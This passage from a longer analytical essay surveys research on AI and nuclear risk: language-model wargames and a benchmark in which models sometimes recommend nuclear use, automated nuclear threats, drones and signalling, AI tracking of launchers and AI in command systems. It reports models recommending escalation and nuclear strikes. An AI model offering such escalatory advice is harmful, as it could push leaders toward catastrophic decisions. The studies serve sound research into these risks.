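Some of the disagreement was minor, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. But on about a quarter of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another. The researchers shuffled the options each time and ran the models at a setting that leaves some randomness in their answers, so perfect agreement was unlikely. Commercial chatbots usually have some randomness too. Greater consistency also didn't mean greater caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often,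 at 1.9 percent.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the added pressure. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. These differences do not necessarily show bias, since Pakistan does threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on most of the other models.

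Models that showed restraint on one subject did not always show it on another. Almost every response advised against building nuclear weapons, but GLM and Gemini rejected arms-control agreements about 70 percent of the time. Claude also rejected them more often than most models did, although it was one of the less forceful models in a crisis.

### Why the two studies look so different

One study found nuclear use in 95 percent of games and the other in less than 2 percent of responses, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. The figures differ partly because one counts games and the other counts responses. A game contains many decisions, and a single nuclear strike in any of them is enough to include the whole game in the 95 percent.

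Payne's games contained about 650 decisions. In his appendix, he counts 28 actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use that were followed by another turn. If both players had also taken such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70. So between 4 and 11 percent of decisions reached that level. This is still higher than the rate in the benchmark, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

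The same arithmetic makes the benchmark less reassuring. An average game in the tournament had 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent.

A language model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike may still recommend one if leaders consult it often enough, although real decisions are not independent and a crisis changes after every move.

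### Text, temperament or rules

Payne, Panda and Reddie, and a pair of analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each locate the main source of escalation somewhere different.

Panda and Reddie point to the models' training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after the first few explosions. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and leaders' private doubts seldom appear online. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

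The training-text explanation is plausible, and it fits a 2026 experiment by R. Touchent, which Jensen and colleagues cite. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is different. But the explanation doesn't easily account for why Payne's three models behaved very differently from one another, since they had presumably learned from much the same strategic literature.

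Payne puts more weight on each model's disposition. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2, playing against itself in the same scenario, did not go beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from the stage of training in which developers reward answers that people rate highly, and that a deadline can overcome it. He cannot check this, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training. He mainly credits this kind of training with holding GPT-5.2 back, although Panda and Reddie describe him as blaming it for escalation.

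In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Livermore analysts League and Dawson (2026) suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game gives its players. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say this cannot settle the matter. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's had to choose from a menu.

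Some older evidence supports them. When Lamparth and colleagues left the president's list of priorities out of the briefing in the Taiwan game, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats less often. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations that also suggest the set-up matters. He gave military doctrine and material from human wargames to a model, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use was usually limited, and tended to come when a country was about to lose a conventional war. Keay doesn't say how often it happened or which model he used.

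Goals can't be the whole explanation, though. Models in the benchmark had only to say how a country should proceed, with no instruction to win, and GLM still chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE. The evidence so far suggests that both the model and the game matter, since behavior varies between models under the same rules and also changes within a single model when the rules change, but it is much less clear which matters more.

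### Experiments that would settle it

League and Dawson propose a fairly cheap experiment. Researchers would keep the model version and scenario fixed and vary only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose actions from a menu. League and Dawson estimate a few hundred runs would be enough. If nuclear use rises mainly when players have a goal, earlier studies were largely measuring the effect of the rules they gave players.

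This would not separate the influence of training text from that of disposition, because both are already in the model. Researchers would have to compare several models and retrain at least one to separate the two.

| What researchers would change | Explanation tested | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Give players a goal, or none | Goals | The same model escalates mainly when it has one |
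| Offer a menu, or free-form moves | Format | The same model escalates mainly with the menu |
| Use several models in the same games | Disposition | The same models are the most aggressive in every version |
| Retrain a copy on accounts of de-escalation | Training text | The copy escalates less than the original |
| Put human experts in the same game | Rules | The experts escalate about as much as the models |

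Running one model many times measures that model precisely, including whatever bias it has, so it cannot replace comparisons with other models and with people. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

The biggest gap in these studies is in comparing models with people. Only the Taiwan game compared them directly, but it offered no nuclear options, and the models it tested are now old. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same questions as the models. American officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons in Cold War wargames, but those games used different scenarios and rules. Having a few dozen experts play Payne's game would show whether its rules push people towards nuclear weapons too.

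Developers have also released stronger models since these tests. Better reasoning might make a model more careful, or just better at producing reasons to escalate. In the Taiwan game, a newer model did not behave more like the experts. Researchers will have to repeat the tests on newer models instead of assuming that the results carry over.

### Advice to a human leader

Nobody in these studies proposes letting a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie add that we can learn about models from games between them, but not about how people would behave in a crisis. But people already ask models for advice, and the results are relevant to how far they should trust it.

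Staff preparing a question for a model would naturally include what the government wants and how soon it has to act, but these details seem to have made models more aggressive in some experiments. It would be sensible to ask again without them and see whether the advice changes. Staff should also ask the same question several times and show the leader all the answers, because otherwise someone who wants a tougher recommendation can keep asking until the model gives one.

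RUSI's Keay thinks AI is most useful for exploring the many ways a crisis could develop, rather than for predicting what will happen. A model used that way could show leaders dangers that a small staff would miss, but its list of possibilities will have the same gaps as its advice. In about 650 decisions, Payne's models never made even a symbolic concession. A president choosing from a model's list might never see an option like the secret US agreement in 1962 to remove its missiles from Turkey, which helped to end the Cuban Missile Crisis.

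However, a model may be more cautious with a person than against another model. In the benchmark, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of responses. When the researchers reran some questions with "none of the above" as an option, the models' own suggestions more often leaned towards restraint or cooperation than force.

None of these experiments tested whether people follow a model's advice. A leader might dismiss a reckless recommendation, or might find it easier to make a nuclear threat that a computer had already suggested. Researchers could test this in the Hoover Institution's game by giving half the teams a model's recommendation before they decide, making some of those recommendations deliberately aggressive, and comparing what the teams do.

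## Threats and signals sent through machines

Governments can make threats they don't intend to carry out, and their rivals know it, so a threat alone is weak evidence of what a government will do. To be believed, a government needs to send what political scientists call a costly signal, an act it would be less willing to take if it were bluffing.

In a 1997 article, James Fearon described two ways a government can send a credible signal. It can sink costs by spending something it will not get back, such as the money it takes to move an army to a border. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. For example, a president who promises on television to defend an ally spends nothing, but voters may punish him if he breaks the promise.

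Neither method works well for nuclear threats. Moving missiles does not make it sensible to attack a country that can retaliate, and for a leader who backs down, losing an election is much better than a nuclear war. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless his partner gives in, his partner won't believe him, because both would die. But he can step closer to the edge, where he might slip, and his partner may give in to get him to come back.

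Simple arithmetic shows why a small risk can be enough. Suppose giving in would cost a government L, war would cost it W, and resisting adds a probability p of war. Giving in is the better choice if

p × W > L, or p > L ÷ W.

A government that thinks war would be 200 times as bad as giving in should give in once resisting adds more than a 0.5 percent chance of war. The government making the threat runs the same risk, so the contest favours whichever side minds the risk less. Leaders don't calculate like this, but they may still give in when there is a small chance of a war that nobody would start on purpose.

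### Kennedy's programmed ships

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz used the Cuban Missile Crisis to examine how a threat changes when a machine would carry it out. Kennedy blockaded Cuba in October 1962 with ships whose crews waited for orders. If he had instead sent ships programmed to fire on any vessel that crossed the line, the threat would have been more credible, because Khrushchev could not have hoped that Kennedy would lose his nerve at the last moment, but Kennedy could not have changed his mind either.

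Kennedy needed to make exceptions. On 25 October the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* reached the blockade, and he let it through. Ships programmed to enforce the blockade would have fired on it. He could have had them programmed to ignore tankers only if he had thought of that beforehand, and each exception would have given Khrushchev a way around the blockade. Moscow would also have had to warn every captain in time, in a week when it could not reach the submarine B-59.

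The threat would have worked only if Khrushchev believed it. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, but only if the other driver sees him do it. Khrushchev could not have seen inside the ships' computers, and Kennedy would have had good reason to keep a secret way of calling the ships off.

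The closest real precedent is the Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Its sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the system detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the decision. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. Because the Soviet government did not announce the system, it would have been useless as a public threat.

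### An automated threat over Estonia

Horowitz later tested the idea with Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three survey experiments about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Respondents first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons.

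They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

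The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 British respondents, each of whom read one version of the explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 respondents and left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order. The table shows what automation added to the explicit threat.

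| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, not significant | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

The MPs became more willing to back down without finding the automated threat any more believable. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the study, suggests two reasons. The MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and decided not to take the chance. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down to a machine. The result is fairly fragile, since nine percent of 117 MPs is about ten people.

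How much automation contributed depends on how support is measured. On a seven-point scale, making the threat explicit shifted MPs' support by 0.39 points, and automating it shifted support by another 0.18. But when the researchers reduced the scale to support or no support, automation accounted for about nine of the 13 percentage points by which support fell. In the first public survey, 35 percent of respondents considered nuclear use likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. An aggressor could therefore get some of the benefit by making an explicit threat without automating it.

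The public's fear of accidents complicates the argument that automation helps the aggressor. A threat is supposed to make defiance more dangerous than compliance. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not. Taken literally, these figures mean that crossing the line added no more danger with automation than without it. People may have backed down just because the situation as a whole frightened them more. Schwartz and Horowitz think this fear could work in the aggressor's favour, but a government that expected an accident whatever it did might attack the launch system first.

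Some scholars doubt that nuclear threats work except in self-defence, including Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who studied historical cases. Sceptics often cite the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation, but India fought back. The surveys are somewhat at odds with the sceptics' view, since explicit threats did make people less willing to defend Estonia. But between 42 and 47 percent of the public in the first survey still supported crossing Putin's line after he had threatened to attack their own country.

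A real government would also have to prove that its system existed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a government would not share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation makes threats more persuasive, governments without automated systems have a reason to claim they have them. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that it is enough for a rival to think the claim is reasonably likely to be true. They may be right, but their surveys did not test this, because every respondent read that intelligence agencies had already confirmed the threat.

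### When the casualty is a drone

Machines can also make a commitment less credible. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia. If Russia killed British soldiers there, a British government would find it hard to stay out of the war. Replacing these soldiers with drones would put fewer lives at risk, but it would also make it easier for Britain to stay out.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, had national security professionals play through a crisis in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022). According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. Wargames usually include few teams, so this split is not a reliable estimate of how often real governments would hold back. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey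 experiment to check the result.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. Tensions were already high because the United States had left the nuclear agreement. The World (2022) concludes that no wider war followed because the aircraft was a drone, and that it is much harder to go to war over lost equipment than over a death.

President Trump's account partly supports this. He said the next day that he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". So he did hold back because the aircraft was unmanned, but only after the US had prepared strikes that no team in the wargames had proposed. He may also have had other reasons, such as his reluctance to start a war in the Middle East.

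In December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. Two days later, the same president ordered strikes on five sites belonging to the Iranian-backed militia he blamed. Lin-Greenberg's argument predicts this response, although US-Iranian relations had also worsened in the six months since the earlier incident.

### More incidents, each less dangerous

If losing a drone calls for less retaliation, governments may send drones where they would not send crews. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the government that sends them. In *Wargame of Drones*, an earlier version of his study, Lin-Greenberg (2018) also argues that drones lead states to use force more often, but he adds that they help keep each crisis from escalating.

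Whether drones make escalation more or less likely overall depends on which effect is larger. If drones triple the number of shootdowns, each shootdown must be less than a third as likely to escalate for the total risk to fall. The wargames cover only what happens after a shootdown. The increase in shootdowns would be difficult to measure, because nobody knows which drone flights would otherwise have had a crew and which would not have happened.

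Drones are also more tempting targets than crewed aircraft. After the 2019 incident, an Iranian general said that an American patrol plane with 35 people on board had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to fire at the plane. If he was telling the truth, Iran showed some restraint by picking the target less likely to start a war, but it might not have fired at all if the plane had been the only target.

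Governments also cannot assume that a rival will always tolerate the loss of a machine. The United States could replace one Global Hawk drone, but if it relied on thousands of drones to stop an invasion of Taiwan, losing them might mean losing the war. American leaders might then retaliate even if no Americans had died. Being attacked by a drone is also very different from losing one, because drone attacks still kill people.

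### Authority that a rival cannot see

During the Cold War, governments often signalled with movements that their rivals could watch, such as sending bombers to other airfields or ordering a fleet out of port. A weapon's authority to fire is much harder to observe, because it may depend on a setting in its software. A patrol boat that waited for an officer's approval on Monday might fire by itself on Tuesday. An update could change a whole fleet overnight without any visible movement, and a rival that had spent months learning how the boats behaved would not know its knowledge was out of date.

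This makes both threats and reassurances harder to believe. Kennedy would have had to convince Khrushchev that nobody could override the programmed ships, while a government that promises human control has to convince its rivals that its commanders can still intervene. In both cases, the rival would have to trust a setting that the other side could easily reverse. Players in RAND's wargame changed their systems' autonomy to show resolve, but in a real crisis the other side might not notice the change.

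A rival may also see signals that nobody sent. Suppose a drone approaches a disputed island and turns back ten kilometres away. The government that sent it may have ordered it to turn back as a concession, its battery may have been low, or its software may have kept it outside a fixed boundary. A rival that mistakes a low battery for a concession may push harder the next day.

### Making restraint visible

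Rivals can see limits on hardware more easily than limits on software. A navy could keep its uncrewed boats too far away to attack a rival's ships, or give them too little fuel to reach a rival's coast. An air force can put people on board its aircraft. In 2016, while the United States was developing the nuclear-capable B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its bomber force said he planned on the aircraft having a crew. Rivals can watch whether pilots climb in, although this would not show how much the software decides in flight.

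Engineers could also build a mechanical switch that an officer has to turn before a ship's missiles can launch. Foreign inspectors could examine the switch without reading any code, though they would struggle to rule out a hidden way around it. The switch would also slow the ship's response to an attack. That disadvantage might lead a rival to believe the signal, because a government planning to let software start the shooting would not want the delay.

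A navy could show its restraint through behaviour, for example by inviting observers to an exercise in which its uncrewed boats hold fire under provocation. The exercise would be evidence only about the software installed that day. A long record of tense encounters without shooting would be more convincing, but a rival would still have to wonder whether the navy had changed the settings for a crisis.

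Governments can also commit themselves to restraint. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that nuclear powers formally agree not to automate nuclear launches and write the ban into domestic law. They concede that verifying compliance might be impossible, but a leader who secretly automated a launch system would then be breaking the law and would need the engineers and officers who helped to keep quiet. The ban would be more reassuring from a country where such people can go to a court or a newspaper. It would probably reassure others least if it came from Russia, which has not made the kind of public commitment to human control that the United States, China, Britain and France have.

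## AI and the survival of nuclear retaliatory forces

A government has the most reason to automate its nuclear weapons, or to fire them early, when it fears an enemy could destroy them first. Strategists call this "use or lose" pressure. A state under this pressure may disperse its weapons, sending mobile launchers out of their garrisons and submarines out of port. It may give local commanders authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital. It may also plan to launch as soon as its radars show incoming missiles, or even before.

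These steps make the weapons harder to eliminate, but they also make an accidental war more likely. Moving launchers out of their garrisons looks like preparation for an attack. Local commanders may misjudge what is happening, and radar reports may be false.

Firing first is the least attractive response, because the enemy would probably still have enough weapons to destroy the country that fired. A government that loses only its missiles, by contrast, may survive. The pressure to fire is therefore strongest when leaders think that a nuclear attack is coming anyway or that the enemy intends to overthrow them. Because this pressure depends on what leaders believe, fear of a capability that the enemy doesn't have can still lead them to fire.

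### Finding launchers and submarines

Truck-mounted missiles survive by moving, and missile submarines by staying quiet in a large ocean. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how AI could threaten both. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and software could combine the drones' data with other intelligence quickly enough to track a launcher almost in real time.

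Speed matters a great deal here. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives 15 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the missile arrives after three minutes, the area shrinks to about 13 square kilometres. (Roads narrow the search in both cases.)

To strike within three minutes, an attacker would need weapons already waiting nearby. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, says a conventional weapon circling near a launcher could destroy it sooner than a nuclear missile could arrive, so the United States might eventually need fewer nuclear weapons. That reduction would be unlikely to reassure the launcher's owner, because the launcher could be destroyed with less warning.

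Horowitz doubts that an attacker could find and destroy a whole retaliatory force. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once across a large country, send the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved, while the enemy tried to hide them.

At sea, an attacker could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines use, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean collected ocean data and tried to train software to track submarines better than people can. But underwater drones are small and have little power, and sending messages through seawater is difficult. Watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take a great many sensors.

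Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, though he says that even a 10 percent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Chris McGuire, another former official in the same interview, is "profoundly worried". He thinks that AI will need much less signal to pick a submarine out of the noise, and that nobody should count on submarines staying hidden, even for the next five to ten years. He would still build America's new missile submarines. Neither man cites test results, so their disagreement is mostly about how fast sensors will improve.

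### Fast defeats, dead leaders and shared systems

A state could also come under pressure without anyone hunting its nuclear weapons, as in James Acton's example of China rapidly losing a war over Taiwan. At first Chinese leaders might fear losing the war more than losing their missiles. But the two fears would merge if the Americans also destroyed radars and command posts that China's nuclear forces relied on.

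Horowitz replies that countries already plan to use nuclear weapons when a conventional war goes badly, so a fast defeat would not necessarily change much. He accepts that shared command systems complicate this argument. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and SIPRI says it typically stores warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Separate storage leaves more time to catch a mistake, but it might make Chinese leaders more afraid of a surprise attack.

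An attacker might also try to kill the leaders who would order retaliation. AI could help find them by combining intercepted calls, camera footage and records of their movements. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law shows how a weak state might respond. It allows nuclear use if leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming, and provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers command of the nuclear forces.

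Finally, an attacker may hit systems that conventional and nuclear forces share. Acton (2018) points out in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach such systems in space or far from the fighting. Chinese or Russian strikes could therefore degrade America's nuclear command, and American strikes could degrade theirs.

The war in Ukraine has partly tested whether nuclear restraint holds when AI-enabled weapons strike nuclear forces. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. The doctrine that Putin revised in 2024 includes drones among the air attacks that could justify nuclear use, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It still had missiles in silos and submarines, so the strikes never threatened its ability to retaliate. A country with a few dozen launchers might have reacted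 differently.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker can destroy each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average, five survive. To destroy them all, the attacker has to succeed 100 times in a row, and the chance of that is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent.

If the probability for each launcher is 0.99, the chance of destroying them all is 37 percent.

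| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

An attacker facing 100 launchers gains almost nothing by improving from 90 to 95 percent, but a great deal by improving from 95 to 99 percent. Tracking software could therefore improve for years without threatening a large force and then become a threat fairly suddenly.

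Even a 95 percent chance of destroying a launcher is difficult to achieve. The attacker has to find the launcher, reach it before it moves and then destroy it. If each step works 98 percent of the time, all three work only about 94 percent of the time. Better software would help mainly with finding and reaching the launcher.

SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, while the smaller arsenals of countries such as India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. One remedy is to build more launchers. If each launcher independently has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, going from 20 launchers to 100 cuts the chance of losing them all from 36 percent to 0.6 percent. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

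### One failure or success shared by every launcher

Each launcher's survival would not really be independent of the others', because an attacker would probably use the same satellites and software to find all of them. Anything that caused the software to make a mistake in one place could cause the same mistake everywhere.

Suppose the tracking works 96 percent of the time, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. The other 4 percent of the time, the defender's decoys fool the software completely and every launcher survives. The average number of survivors is still about five:

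0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.96.

But the chance that none survives is now 0.96 × 0.37, or about 35 percent.

One success can also affect every launcher. Go back to independent strikes at 0.95, and add a 10 percent chance that a cyberattack stops launch orders from reaching the whole force. The chance that no launcher can fire becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.006 ≈ 10.5 percent.

| Assumption | Average number able to fire | Chance that none can | Chance that all 100 can |
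|---|---|---|---|
| Independent strikes | 5 | 0.6% | Practically nil |
| Tracking may fail for every launcher | 5 | 35% | 4% |
| Cyberattack may cut off every launcher | 4.5 | 10.5% | Practically nil |
| A single event decides everything | 5 | 95% | 5% |

The same average can involve very different risks for the attacker. If each strike succeeds or fails independently, the attacker can be almost certain that some launchers will survive. If all the strikes rely on the same tracking system, it has a fair chance of escaping retaliation altogether and a small chance of facing the entire force. A cautious government would still refuse that risk, but one that overlooked the possibility of all the strikes failing together might accept it. That possibility would be easy to overlook, because an attacker can test its software on old images of launchers but not against a trick that the enemy is saving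 for war.

A state vulnerable to such a cyberattack might delegate launch authority to local commanders. Cutting their link to the capital would then no longer prevent retaliation, but an accident or a mistaken commander could start a nuclear war.

The damage a single attack can do depends on the network's design. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) explains that a network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of it. A network with many small connections survives better but costs more. She expects attackers to find hubs most tempting when the nuclear network is separate from the conventional one, because they can be surer what they are hitting. Separating the networks to prevent misunderstandings could therefore make a deliberate attack more attractive, unless the state also builds many alternative connections.

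### The cyber-nuclear wargames

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people behave when one cyberattack could disable a nuclear force. Over two years, 580 players in 115 teams took part at places including Norway, Thailand, Argentina and the US Naval War College. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

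The researchers randomly told teams whether they could launch a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command system, and whether the neighbour could do the same to them. Either attack was likely to work and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Planned a cyberattack on nuclear command, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
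|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A cyberattack only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | See below | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | See below | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9 percent did in the second. None of the teams with only a vulnerability used them, though these teams should have been the quickest to fire if use-or-lose pressure had driven the players. No team with a vulnerability gave fear of it as a reason for using nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, 60 percent of players on teams with only a vulnerability said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

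Teams that had a cyberattack of their own were more dangerous. The briefing described both sides' cyberattacks with the same uncertainty, but players tended to trust their own and play down the enemy's. A little over 30 percent of the teams without one still included a cyberattack on nuclear command in their second plan, although nothing in the briefing indicated that they had the means. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other attacks, and only four did not plan to use it.

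Vulnerable teams did take other risks, and many turned to delegation or automation to make sure they could retaliate. One gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

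The results on nuclear use come from roughly ten teams, so the gap between 21 and 11 percent could easily be due to chance. Players also wrote a plan without facing a live opponent, and only 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a more powerful cyberattack than a state is likely to have. That makes the restraint of the vulnerable teams more impressive, but it may exaggerate how boldly real governments would use such a weapon. The cyberattack also blocked the weapons only temporarily, and players who expected to lose them permanently might have felt more pressure to fire.

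Subject to those limits, the games suggest that tracking software could be dangerous mainly because of how it changes its owner's behavior. A government that believes it can find every launcher may attack, even if the enemy would have stayed calm. It would also have to keep the ability secret, since an enemy that learned of it would change its routines. Lindsay makes a similar point about cyber operations against nuclear command, which give governments reason to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. The enemy might then stand firm because it did not know how vulnerable it was.

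### Hiding from the machines

AI can also help a state hide its nuclear forces. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI may increase uncertainty in war rather than reduce it, because states can use it for deception as well as detection. A defender could use software to plan movements that avoid satellites, or to give decoys the same daily routines as real launchers.

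Suppose a state hides its 100 launchers among 900 decoys, and an attacker has 300 weapons that never miss. If the attacker cannot tell launchers from decoys, it hits about 30 launchers and 70 survive. If its software correctly identifies 95 percent of the launchers and 95 percent of the decoys, it labels 95 launchers and 45 decoys as launchers. The attacker has enough weapons to hit all 140, and only five launchers survive.

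Decoys are useful only while they fool the attacker's software, and neither side can be sure whether they do. Geist's argument is strongest when the attacker needs near-perfect success, because the defender then has to fool it only a few times. The argument does less to ease the defender's fear of losing its forces, because a government knows how many decoys it has but not whether the enemy's software can tell them from real weapons.

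Horowitz thinks the danger depends on how confident a state is in its second strike. A state that trusts its submarines has little reason to accept an unreliable algorithm in exchange for speed. A more vulnerable state, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. Such a state might also want uncrewed submarines with nuclear weapons, which could stay at sea for much longer but would have no crew to question an order.

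Russia does not fit this theory well. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it built Perimeter and has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz suggests that Russia depends more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. He also argues that authoritarian governments may prefer machines because they distrust their soldiers. McGuire gives a similar reason for Perimeter, and says the United States has less need of such a system because it trusts its people to carry out a president's order. A state's confidence in its second strike probably affects how much it automates, but other factors must matter too.

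If Horowitz is even partly right, a state that uses AI to hunt a rival's missiles also gives the rival a reason to automate. Vaddi describes a version of this dilemma for the United States, which wants other countries to feel secure about their second strike in peacetime but would want to find and destroy their weapons in a nuclear war. The United States is therefore unlikely to give up better ways of finding submarines.

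### AI in warning and command systems

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to warn, order and control its nuclear forces. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into these systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use.

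American officials have been more enthusiastic than this suggests. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but would keep AI subordinate to people. McGuire says that AI must be used throughout nuclear command, control and communications because it will greatly improve early warning, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Congress has promoted AI for combining sensor data and intelligence, told the Pentagon to ensure that AI adds no risk to strategic forces, and called for positive human action in carrying out nuclear decisions.

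It is unclear how much of this is in use. In the 2026 interview, Vaddi described AI as slowly entering the software that supports nuclear decisions, but he did not name a working system. Even less is public about Russia and China. All nuclear powers have strong reasons for secrecy, so the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to what they are testing.

Early warning is the most obvious use of AI, but there has never been a large missile attack to learn from, so developers have to train the software on simulated ones. A simulation includes only the false alarms its designers thought of, and might well have left out the sunlit clouds that confused the Soviet system in Petrov's case.

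AI can also influence nuclear decisions without being part of NC3. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on Chinese troop movements, and another office might use the summary in a warning to the president. Shanahan thinks these indirect routes deserve at least as much attention as automated launch, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Requiring disclosure for the final document would be easy, but enforcing it for every summary that went into the document would be much harder.

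## Covert action as a way to compete without open war

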